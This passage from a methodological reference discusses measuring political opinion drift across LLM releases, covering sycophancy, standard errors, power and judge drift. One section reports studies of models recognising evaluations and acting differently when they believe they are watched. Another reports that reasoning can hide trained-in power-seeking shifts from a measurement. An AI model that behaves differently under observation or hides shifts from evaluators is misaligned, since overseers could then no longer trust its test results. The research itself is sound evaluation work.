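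The large asymmetry may not hold elsewhere either. In Timoneda's conversations, users revealed their views gradually and never named a party. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 on abortion with no information about the user, 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives, so it moved by similar amounts in both directions.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 policy dilemmas and told 13 models the user's political identity, the user's opinion on the dilemma, both or neither. Models that changed their answers a lot in response to an opinion did not necessarily change them in response to an identity, and the two cues together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A new release could therefore be less sycophantic than the last on one test and more sycophantic on another. A series of measurements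 should include at least a left-wing user, a right-wing user and one whose politics are not stated, and use the same introductions for every release.

### Does recognising a test change the answers?

A model may answer differently when it detects that it is being tested. If newer releases detect tests more often, their test answers could become more cautious from release to release while their answers to ordinary users stay the same.

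In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise evaluations. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more evaluation-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in every closed family. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and Anthropic's scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89.

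The rise is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's series begins with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and ends with the large Opus 4.6, so model size may explain much of the rise. Changing the question shifted a single model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the steps between OpenAI's models. All of these models now have successors, and the benchmark measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted.

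Other evidence comes from models that mention unprompted that they may be taking a test. A LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports a rate of 10 to 15 percent in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1 to 3 percent in earlier models. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than in prior models. These rates depend on what the scorer counts. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from an older set of test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often that Anthropic no longer trusted the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same problem can end a long-running series even if its questions never change.

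Several experiments suggest that recognising a test changes answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when told in the prompt that this was a test of alignment (whether a model acts in line with human values). Support at home and the chance of success also counted for less, and for nine models the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

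The announcement in that experiment named the test's subject, which may affect answers more than the mention of a test does. *HarvestBench* (2026) separates the two effects in a farming game where models can pay to avoid killing animals. When the instructions mentioned only an evaluation, a Claude Sonnet model's kill rate fell from 19 to 10 percent, while a Haiku model's showed no significant change. When the instructions added that the treatment of animals would be scored, both models' rates fell below 1 percent. A political questionnaire is closer to the second case, because its questions make its subject obvious.

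Models, like people, often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found that this effect was large in nine models given ordinary personality questionnaires. It shrank considerably when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that the effect is particularly strong in models further trained to follow instructions, and on familiar topics such as gender and race. Developers usually repeat that training for each release, so the strength of the effect could change between releases.

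There is also evidence that recognising a test matters little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls the findings mixed. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' mentions of a test had limited effect on what they then did. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, which would add to the missing answers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes signs of test awareness with apparently only modest effects on behaviour. Kaplan found at least as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

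The most direct evidence on political opinions comes from an extra condition in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. They introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI models, and each model's share of Democratic-leaning answers stayed within 5 points of the default. This could mean that recognition has little effect on political answers. But the models already took the unnamed asker for a researcher, so the introduction may have added no new information.

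Researchers can't reliably keep a model from suspecting a test by telling it that it is talking to a real user. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still judged themselves to be in a test 15 to 55 percent of the time, apparently because of the style of the prompts. It is probably better to write some items the way users write, with a reason for asking and no answer options. If the trend is as large in those items as in the questionnaire, growing recognition of tests probably doesn't explain it.

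### What models express in ordinary use

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by studying what models write to real users. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, analyzes 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample is split equally between Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and across 20 languages.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier Anthropic study had found in Claude's replies. They merged these into 339, such as "accuracy" and "encouragement", and used Claude to label each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and reduced them to four scales, none of which is a political left–right scale. Each scale runs between two groups of values. The scales run from deference (going along with what the user wants) to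 caution (guarding against harm), from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour about uncertainty to polished execution.

Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24 standard deviations and toward depth by 0.23, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a conversation from the average. Opus 4.6 leaned the other way on both, by 0.09 toward deference and 0.08 toward brevity. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three, at 0.17. The difference in caution between the two Opus releases is 0.33 standard deviations. If both models' scores follow bell curves with that standard deviation, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59 percent of the time. The change is detectable, but most users would struggle to notice it in a single conversation.

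A difference between releases could come from the users instead of the model. Suppose both releases express caution in 60 percent of medical conversations and 20 percent of coding conversations. If a fifth of the older release's conversations are medical and the rest are about coding, it expresses caution in 28 percent overall. If the newer release's conversations are half medical and half coding, the figure is 40 percent. The newer release looks 12 percentage points more cautious, although both releases are equally cautious within each topic.

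Anthropic adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and the values the user expressed, and sampled languages equally. Without equal sampling, a model with more Hindi-speaking users would have looked warmer, because Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. These steps probably remove most of the differences caused by who uses each model and what they ask, but not all of them. People who want blunt criticism may choose a model known for it, then ask in ways that the task and topic labels don't capture. Adjusting for users' values can also remove part of a model's own effect. If its warnings lead users to talk about risk, for example, that concern may be counted as one of the users' values.

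The Decoder points out that the four scales cover only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after these adjustments, so two releases could differ in many ways that the scales don't measure. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are also just two releases from one line of models. Researchers could reduce the dependence on users by sending the same sample of real opening messages to every release, but they would lose the rest of each conversation, in which the user reacts to the model.

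Hedging alone can move a model's score on a political questionnaire toward the centre, and users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Guarded answers to direct questions may also hide firmer positions. In *PoliticsBench*, judges rated how strongly models committed to a stance, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in role-play scenarios that put the model under growing pressure to decide.

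### Do stated answers reveal values at all?

Some researchers doubt that questionnaire answers are good evidence of a model's values. Besides the problems of wording and forced choice, the reasons a model gives may not match its verdict, according to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026). *PoliticsBench* goes further, describing models as having no beliefs or opinions and only reproducing patterns from human writing. Those patterns can still change from release to release.

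Kaplan objects to asking a model to describe itself, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the description. On this view, researchers should observe what the model does. In *HarvestBench*, for example, one model wrote in its reasoning that it would treat the simulated livestock with respect, but then killed 38.7 percent of the animals. Most political items fall between a self-description and an action. "I agree that the rich should pay more tax" describes a view, but it is also the behaviour that matters when a user has asked for advice on how to vote.

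Still, the answers are not arbitrary. The left lean in Törnberg and Schimmel's default condition appeared in all six models and on three separately designed instruments. Anthropic's scales match what users and staff had noticed about the three models, although those staff work for the company that built the scales. Kaplan also compared answers with readings of a model's internal state. The two moved together in a Llama model trained on growing shares of harmful advice, but in a model that reasons before answering, the reasoning could hide the shift.

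Törnberg and Schimmel, Fu and colleagues, and Timoneda reject the idea that a model has a fixed position that the right question would uncover. Timoneda describes a system's politics as a policy about whom to answer, what to say and when to decline, and this policy depends on the topic and the user. This description fits the evidence on Grok better than a single score does. Models could still have stable tendencies, however. Survey researchers have known for decades that people adjust their answers to the interviewer, and they still measure attitudes by varying the interviewer and looking for what stays the same.

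The practical test is whether answers to a questionnaire predict anything outside it. The evidence is thin and mixed. In Barmettler's Swiss comparison, the questionnaire did not predict how models leaned on referendums. In *PoliticsBench*, no model's political score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages of the role-play, so the lean was at least stable under pressure. Both studies compared different models at one time, not successive releases. To support a claim that values changed, researchers would need to show that when a release's questionnaire answers shift, the advice, summaries and drafts it writes for users shift in the same direction.

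## How many questions, paraphrases and repeats does a comparison need?

Two releases will almost never get the same score, even if their opinions don't differ. To tell whether a gap reflects a real difference in opinion, a researcher needs enough items, wordings and repeats, and plenty of one can't make up for too few of another. The examples in this section use a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), so one point equals 0.02 on the earlier scale from −1 to +1.

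### Standard errors and paired differences

Suppose a release averages 48 over 60 items. Another researcher could have written 60 different items on the same subjects, and the average would then have been a little higher or lower. The *standard error* is the typical size of that chance difference. If the items are independent of one another,

> standard error = s / √n

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of their scores. With s = 24 and n = 60, the standard error is 3.1 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval, here from 42 to 54. If many researchers repeated the study with fresh items, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the average over all possible items. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

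The formula is old, but people who tested language models mostly ignored it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) first fully explained how to apply it and related methods to model evaluations. Like Messing, Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population.

When two releases answer the same items, the researcher can do much better than compare two averages:

| Item | Older release | Newer release | Difference |
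|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 2 | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| 3 | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| 4 | 65 | 62 | −3 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Average | 50 | 46 | −4 |

The two averages have standard errors of 10.6 and 10.4. If they were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(10.6² + 10.4²) = 14.9, and a difference of −4 would look like noise. But most of that spread comes from variation between items, and the items are the same for both releases. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of only 1.6, so the standard error of their average is 0.7.

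In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and many repeats. Pairing requires no extra questions or repeats, but it does require each model's score on every item, so a researcher who has only another study's published averages can't do it.

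### Answers that come in clusters

Answers to six paraphrases of one question are correlated. If a release answers one paraphrase by opposing rent control, it will probably do the same for the other five. Treating every answer as independent therefore makes the standard error too small.

Miller measured how much this matters on tests of ability. The 2,500 questions in one test, MGSM, are 250 mathematics problems in several languages. The standard error is 0.86 points if the researcher treats every question as independent and 1.62 if the researcher groups each problem with its translations in one *cluster*. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

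For a set of opinion items, the simplest remedy is to average a release's answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages. A study with 60 items, six wordings of each and five repeats of each wording has 1,800 answers but only 60 independent items. Dividing by √1,800 instead of √60 would shrink the standard error by a factor of 5.5.

### The noise in a difference between two releases

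Pairing does not remove the two interactions (the item and wording effects specific to each release) or repeat noise. It also does not remove the *cell* effect, the extra shift in a release's answers to one item in one particular wording, beyond the release's usual shifts for that item and that wording.

Suppose each release answers N items in the same V wordings, R times each, and write s² for the variance of each kind of effect. A release's reactions to items average out over N items, so they add s²(item × release)/N to the variance of its score. Its reactions to wordings average out over only V wordings, however many items there are. Cell effects average out over N × V combinations, and repeat noise over all N × V × R answers. If the two releases' reactions are independent and equally variable, the variance of the difference is twice that of one release:

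> variance of the difference = 2 × [ s²(item × release)/N + s²(wording × release)/V + s²(cell)/(NV) + s²(repeat)/(NVR) ]

Miller's formula includes the terms for items and repeats, and the other two extend it to cover wordings. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose an invented study has 60 items and standard deviations of 15 for item × release, 3 for wording × release, 10 for cells and 20 for repeats. With six wordings and five repeats, the terms in brackets are 3.75 + 1.50 + 0.28 + 0.22 = 5.75. Doubling the sum and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.4 points. One wording with 30 repeats uses the same 1,800 calls per release, but the terms are 3.75 + 9.00 + 1.67 + 0.22 = 14.64, and the standard error is 5.4 points. The wording effect has the smallest standard deviation of the four, but it contributes most of the variance in the one-wording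 design because it isn't averaged over several wordings.

A researcher who counted only repeat noise would get a standard error of √(2 × 400/1,800) = 0.67 for both designs. That is far too small for any general claim, and it does not reflect the difference between the designs.

The standard error determines how small a shift the study can find. At the usual 5 percent level, a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true shift of exactly that size would fall short half the time, because noise is as likely to reduce the measured difference as to increase it. *Power* is the chance of getting a significant result when a shift of a given size is real. For 80 percent power, the true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Every design in this table uses 1,800 calls per release:

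| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error | Shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 30 | 5.4 | 15.2 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 1 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 6 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

With a single wording, the standard error can't fall below √(2 × 9) = 4.2, even with a million items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives the same kind of floor for studies that use a single judge.

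Adding repeats helps least in this example. Raising them from 5 to 25 in the second design would require five times as many responses and reduce the standard error only from 3.39 to 3.34. Metaxa and Engler's suggestion of fifteen to twenty-five repeats makes sense for monitoring the answer to a single prompt, but an average over many items needs far fewer.

But the balance depends on the model and the task. Wang found that on tests with right and wrong answers, repeat noise is usually larger than item noise after pairing, so repeats help a lot. Questionnaire answers can be unstable too. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models that got an identical item twice gave the same answer only 70.5 percent of the time. Each model's average over 35 repeated items was much steadier. Across 50 models, these averages had a correlation of 0.915 between the two rounds.

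The usual method of calculating the standard error, from the spread of the item differences as in the five-item table, gives too small a value when every item uses the same wording. That wording's effect on a release moves all the differences together, so it changes their average but not their spread. In the design with one wording, this method would give about 3.4 instead of the correct 5.4, and fewer than four in five of the "95 percent" intervals would contain the true difference. The researcher has to estimate the wording term separately, from how much the average difference varies between wordings.

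Writing separate paraphrases for each item reduces this problem, because one item's paraphrases are then unrelated to another's and their effects average out over items as well. Separate paraphrases don't help with anything that all the items still share, such as the instruction to choose from five options.

### Claims about these items, or about items like them

Whether the formula should include the item × release term depends on the claim. If the claim is that a release scores further left on the Political Compass Test, it concerns only the test's 62 statements, so the researcher should treat the items as *fixed* and leave the term out. The same applies to a complete set of real decisions, such as every bill that a parliament voted on in a year, and to Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are all public. If the claim is that the release has moved left on politics in general,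 the items are a sample and the term has to stay.

Wordings work the same way. In the invented study with six wordings and five repeats:

| Claim | Standard error | Shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| About these 60 items in these six wordings | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| About these 60 items in any similar wording | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| About similar items in any similar wording | 3.4 | 9.5 |

So 0.67 is the right standard error only for the narrowest claim. It overstates the precision of a broader conclusion, such as that a company's models are moving left. Treating the wordings as fixed is also harder to defend than treating the items as fixed, because hardly anyone cares how a model answers under six particular wordings.

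The items are usually not a random sample, because researchers choose them by judgment or take them from an existing quiz. A standard error cannot correct for topics the questionnaire leaves out, such as immigration.

### How much noise do reported errors leave out?

Messing measured the gap on several tasks with a framework called *total evaluation error*. It estimates the noise from items, prompt wordings, judges, temperatures, repeats and their interactions, then predicts the standard error of designs not yet run. Messing compares this with the naive standard error, which uses only the spread between items in a single set-up. In the paper's latest version, naive errors are 53 to 70 percent too small, so correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide.

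The largest source of noise differs by task. In the April 2026 version, three judges decided whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using five wordings of the instructions. Disagreement between judges over particular responses made up 44 percent of the variance, and wording made up less than 5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between questions made up 43 percent of the variance and wording made up 0.5 percent.

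Wording could still matter for opinions despite these small shares. MMLU questions have correct answers, and the safety test varied only the wording of the judges' instructions. The MMLU result also depends on which prompts are included. Messing later excluded a fifth wording, which mistakenly omitted the request for a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70 percent of the final score's variance.

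Messing's most useful result for opinion studies is that more data can make an interval less trustworthy. The test used 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. A naive 95 percent interval from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs it contained the right value only 78 percent of the time. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and wording, which can differ from the right value.

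Intervals based only on reruns of the same items are narrower still, and Messing advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for command-line tasks, such intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but they separated none after being widened to allow for different tasks and different software around the model.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt's effect differs between models. The study asked 12 models for new uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in originality, but most of that would cancel in a comparison where every model gets the same prompts. The interaction between model and prompt, which would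 not cancel, explained 12 percent, and noise between repeats explained 11 percent. Averaging 100 repeats cuts that noise to about 0.1 percent of the original variance, so in a study with one prompt, the interaction would contribute over a hundred times as much variance as the repeats.

Successive releases are probably more alike than those 12 models, and several of the ten prompts were different strategies rather than paraphrases. The closest evidence on political opinions comes from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who found that the effect of rewording on economic scores differed among four models by up to 1.6 points on a 20-point scale. That equals 8 points on a 100-point scale, about what a wording standard deviation of 3 would produce, so the invented case is plausible.

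### Why temperature 0 does not remove the uncertainty

Repeats are useful even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, because the answers still vary. Cen and colleagues saw this variation in their near-daily measurements. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

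Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests that a machine processes together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with 1.7 for a similar model without reasoning. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation, but researchers who use a company's API can't choose the arithmetic or the hardware. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the order of the calculation often depends on the batch. A model's answer to a political question may therefore vary with how many other people are using the service.

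Perfectly repeatable answers would remove only the last term of the formula. In the invented study with six wordings and five repeats, this would lower the standard error from 3.4 to 3.3.

Temperature 0 can even make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a release agrees with a statement 55 percent of the time and its successor 45 percent. Repeats at an ordinary temperature would show a change of about 10 points. At temperature 0, a one-word answer would flip from always "agree" to always "disagree". A real fall from 95 to 55 percent would not show up at all, because both releases would always answer "agree". Miller shows that if agreement rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, rounding them to 0 or 100 in this way triples the variance between items. It can also shift the average. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study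 the model at that temperature.

### Planning a study

To choose the numbers of items, wordings and repeats in advance, a researcher needs rough values for the four standard deviations. A pilot can supply them. One with 20 items, four wordings and two repeats, for example, takes 160 calls per release. Messing found that a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations about where to spend the budget as a run 4.5 times as large. The pilot needs at least two repeats, because with one the researcher can't separate repeat noise from cell effects. Four wordings give only a crude estimate of the wording term, so it is safer to assume a somewhat higher value.

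Detecting a small step between releases takes many items and wordings. The invented trend near the start of this reference moved by about 0.04 per release, or 2 points on the scale used here. With the standard deviations used here, detecting one such step in politics generally would take around 1,800 items in 75 wordings. A longer series can reveal a trend whose single steps are too small to detect, but the number of releases then limits what can be detected.

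Many studies are too small to support the differences they report. Anand collected 60 improvements from papers that used judges to score models on ordinary tasks. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. On the four sets of items Anand measured, the threshold for significance ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Of the 628 papers Anand audited, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

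*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table with one score per item and model. The library runs paired tests, resamples whole clusters and estimates how many items are needed. Resampling items still misses the effect of a wording that all the items share.

### Testing the measurement itself

A calculated standard error may be wrong because the researcher overlooked a source of noise or made a programming mistake. Kaplan checks for this with a *null test*. Each model answers every question twice, and the analysis treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different releases. The true difference is zero, even if the judge is biased, so only about 5 percent of the 95 percent intervals should exclude zero.

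Kaplan's study of drift uses two sets of 30 basic questions, called *stems*, each with six paraphrases. One set tests whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and the other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan treats the stem as the independent unit and calculates intervals by resampling whole stems. Across 40 model set-ups, two intervals excluded zero on the first set and one on the second, while chance alone would produce about two.

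Passing this test is necessary, but the test covers only repeat noise and errors in the procedure, because both sets of answers come from the same items and wordings. In the invented study, null differences would typically be 0.67 points, while the standard error for a general claim is 3.4. Two samples from the same afternoon also miss changes in the server, which is a reason to collect the second on another day.

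A null test can also reveal too little difference. When Anand first had judges score the same answers repeatedly, 99.8 percent of the repeats were exact copies. The service relaying the requests had stored the first reply and sent it again, which made the repeat noise look like zero.

A measure that always showed zero would pass the null test, so Kaplan also produced shifts of known strength. In one experiment, described earlier, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. The table shows how much more or less often each copy declined extra resources or influence, in percentage points, than a copy trained only on sound advice.

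| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning off, the measured shift grows with the share of harmful answers, as it should. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect a shift until 90 percent of the answers were harmful, although the internal reading for power-seeking had already reached 71 percent of its full shift when 75 percent were harmful.

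This is partly because reasoning pushed all the copies toward the top of the scale, where there is little room for differences, but that alone can't explain a gap of about 30 points. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, though less than real reasoning did, and the evidence for this is weaker. Nobody knows whether reasoning also hides political shifts between ordinary releases. Where a developer lets users switch reasoning off, testing both settings is an easy way to find out.

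Kaplan also broke down the noise in single answers by source. The model's own randomness accounted for 73 to 96 percent and the judge's inconsistency for 2 to 16 percent. The remainder, up to 25 percent, came from real differences between the models that varied from question to question. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would. This conclusion applies only to random scoring errors, not to a judge that consistently favours one release.

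Each stem has twelve answers (two samples for each of six paraphrases), and averaging them reduces the 75 percent share of the noise to about 6 percent of the original total. If the remaining 25 percent affects all of a stem's answers alike, averaging doesn't reduce it, and it makes up about 80 percent of the noise in the final result. Only adding more stems will then reduce it.

With 30 stems and 80 percent power, the smallest shift Kaplan could detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and about 8 to 11 points for a Llama model. Detecting a 5-point shift in the two noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The detectable shift was smaller for Qwen with reasoning on mainly because the model gave the desired answer about 95 percent of the time, which left little room for variation. A political questionnaire on which every release scores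 near one end would look misleadingly precise for the same reason.

### Showing that nothing changed

"No significant change" often means only that the study was too small to tell. Suppose the invented study with six wordings finds a shift of +2 points, with a standard error of 3.4. The 95 percent interval then runs from −4.6 to +8.6. The shift is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a move of 8 points to the right.

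An *equivalence bound* is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval. It shows how large a change the results cannot rule out. Here the interval runs from −3.6 to +7.6, so the bound is ±7.6 points. Researchers use a 90 percent interval because the claim combines two tests at the 5 percent level, one that the shift is not above the upper limit and one that it is not below the lower limit.

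To claim that two releases are practically the same, researchers should decide beforehand what size of change would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tested cheaper ways of running models, set its limit in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Its 220 prompts gave a 95 percent interval of about ±0.11 points, and an interval of ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100 prompts. If the invented study set its limit at 5 points, six wordings and five repeats could never show that the releases are practically the same, because the 90 percent interval would extend 5.6 points either way even if the measured shift were zero.

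In the later drift study, Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but had not fixed it before the measurements. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 percent harmful advice stayed within ±2.9 points of the comparison model. That is good evidence that its answers did not change much, but only at that setting. At a 25 percent dose with reasoning off, the measured shift of −4.7 points was not significant either, but its bound was ±9.2. The steady rise at higher doses suggests this shift was real and 30 stems were too few to establish it.

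## How can a change in the judge be told from a change in the model?

Judges are language models too, so developers update and withdraw them. A series of measurements that runs for several years will probably outlast its first judge, and a new judge can give the same answers different scores.

Suppose answers are scored from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). The old judge gave the old release 40, and a new judge gives the new release 46. The researchers kept the old release's answers, and the new judge gives them 45. Of the six-point shift to the right, five points therefore come from the change of judge and one from the change of release.

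If the old judge still works, it should score the new release as well:

| | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| Old judge, first possibility | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Old judge, second possibility | 40 | 44 | +4 |

In the first case, the judges disagree about each release's position but agree on how much the position changed between releases. In the second, they disagree about the change. The scores alone can't show which judge is right, so someone has to read the answers.

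*Judge drift* is a change in the scores given to the same answers, caused by a change in the judge or its instructions. Replacing the judge can have a very large effect. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained language models on Polish texts from before 1918, had five judges label the same 301 machine-written passages for prejudice. The share labelled prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent, depending on the judge. A small amendment to the criterion, about incomplete passages, changed each judge's rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

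### Rescoring the archive

The safest remedy is to have one judge, with one set of instructions, rescore every stored answer from every release. If the researchers later adopt a better judge, they rescore everything again. Rescoring works even for releases that the developer has withdrawn, because the judge needs only the text of the answers.

Rescoring also lets researchers apply a new standard to old answers. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to rescore the answers from a *Washington Post* test of chatbots' politics under stricter criteria. One criterion was whether an answer that gave both sides still preferred one of them. The two models also scored each other, and the author checked a random subset by hand. Because both the criteria and the judges changed, a gap between these scores and the newspaper's wouldn't show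 how much each change contributed.

Judging can cost more than collecting the answers. In one test for *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they assessed. Researchers who can't afford to rescore everything can rescore the same random sample of items from each release.

The ideal judge for a long series, like the ideal control model, is an open model that the researchers run themselves. It may be less accurate than the best commercial model, but stability probably matters more than a little accuracy when measuring a trend.

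Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. When Kaplan had the same judge label 600 replies twice, 1.5 percent of the labels changed. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even at temperature 0. Researchers should therefore have the old judge score some answers twice before they attribute differences in scores to a new judge.

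### When the old judge is about to disappear

In *overlap scoring*, the old and new judges score the same stored answers while both are still available. This is useful when the archive is too large to rescore, or when researchers want to compare new results with published ones that used the old judge. In the invented series, researchers would find that the new judge scores 5 points higher and subtract 5 points from its scores.

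The overlap doesn't have to be large. If the difference between the judges' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points from answer to answer, 400 independent answers are enough to estimate the average offset to within about 1 point. The choice of answers matters more than their number. As with a change of items, they should come from several releases to show whether the offset is stable. The newest release should be included because its answers are probably the most similar to those of future releases.

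### Why subtracting an offset may not be enough

Two judges can differ in ways that an average hides. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish a shifted scale, a changed order and a loss of resolution. These invented scores for three answers show the difference:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| New judge, shifted scale | 35 | 55 | 75 | 55 |
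| New judge, changed order | 55 | 35 | 75 | 55 |
| New judge, lost resolution | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The average rises by 5 points in every case, but subtracting 5 restores all three old scores only if the scale has shifted. In the other two cases, it corrects the average for these particular answers but not for a different mix of answers. If every answer from the next release resembled A, the old judge would give that release 30. A new judge with either of the other two faults would give it 55, or 50 after the correction.

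If the old judge gave two answers the same score and the new judge gives them different scores, no formula, however elaborate, can produce both new scores from the old score alone. If a judge gives every answer the same score, its scores contain no information about how the answers differ.

Zhang and Yang found examples of all three by having adjacent versions of open models score machine learning research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly because its scale had shifted. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These differences partly cancelled, so the average barely moved.

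Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Its average differed from its predecessor's by only 0.45 standard deviations, which could be mistaken for an ordinary shift. The model still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated good proposals from flawed ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the problem did not occur when the same model judged code reviews, so a judge that works on one questionnaire may fail on another.

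Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from a judge's old scores to its new ones. For both Qwen and Gemma, the line explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. For Qwen, a line fitted on at least 40 ordinary proposals did correct most of the average change. Giving both versions of a judge the same background facts hardly narrowed the gap between their scores, so the newer version's greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain it.

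### An audit before switching

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small, fixed set of answers before relying on it. Their audit takes about 200 calls. It uses 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary, and makes three checks in this order:

| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge tell proposals apart? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
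| Does it rank them as the old judge did? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's agrees with its own second attempt | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale moved? | More than 10 percent of proposals end up on the other side of the cut-off for selection | Correct the scores |

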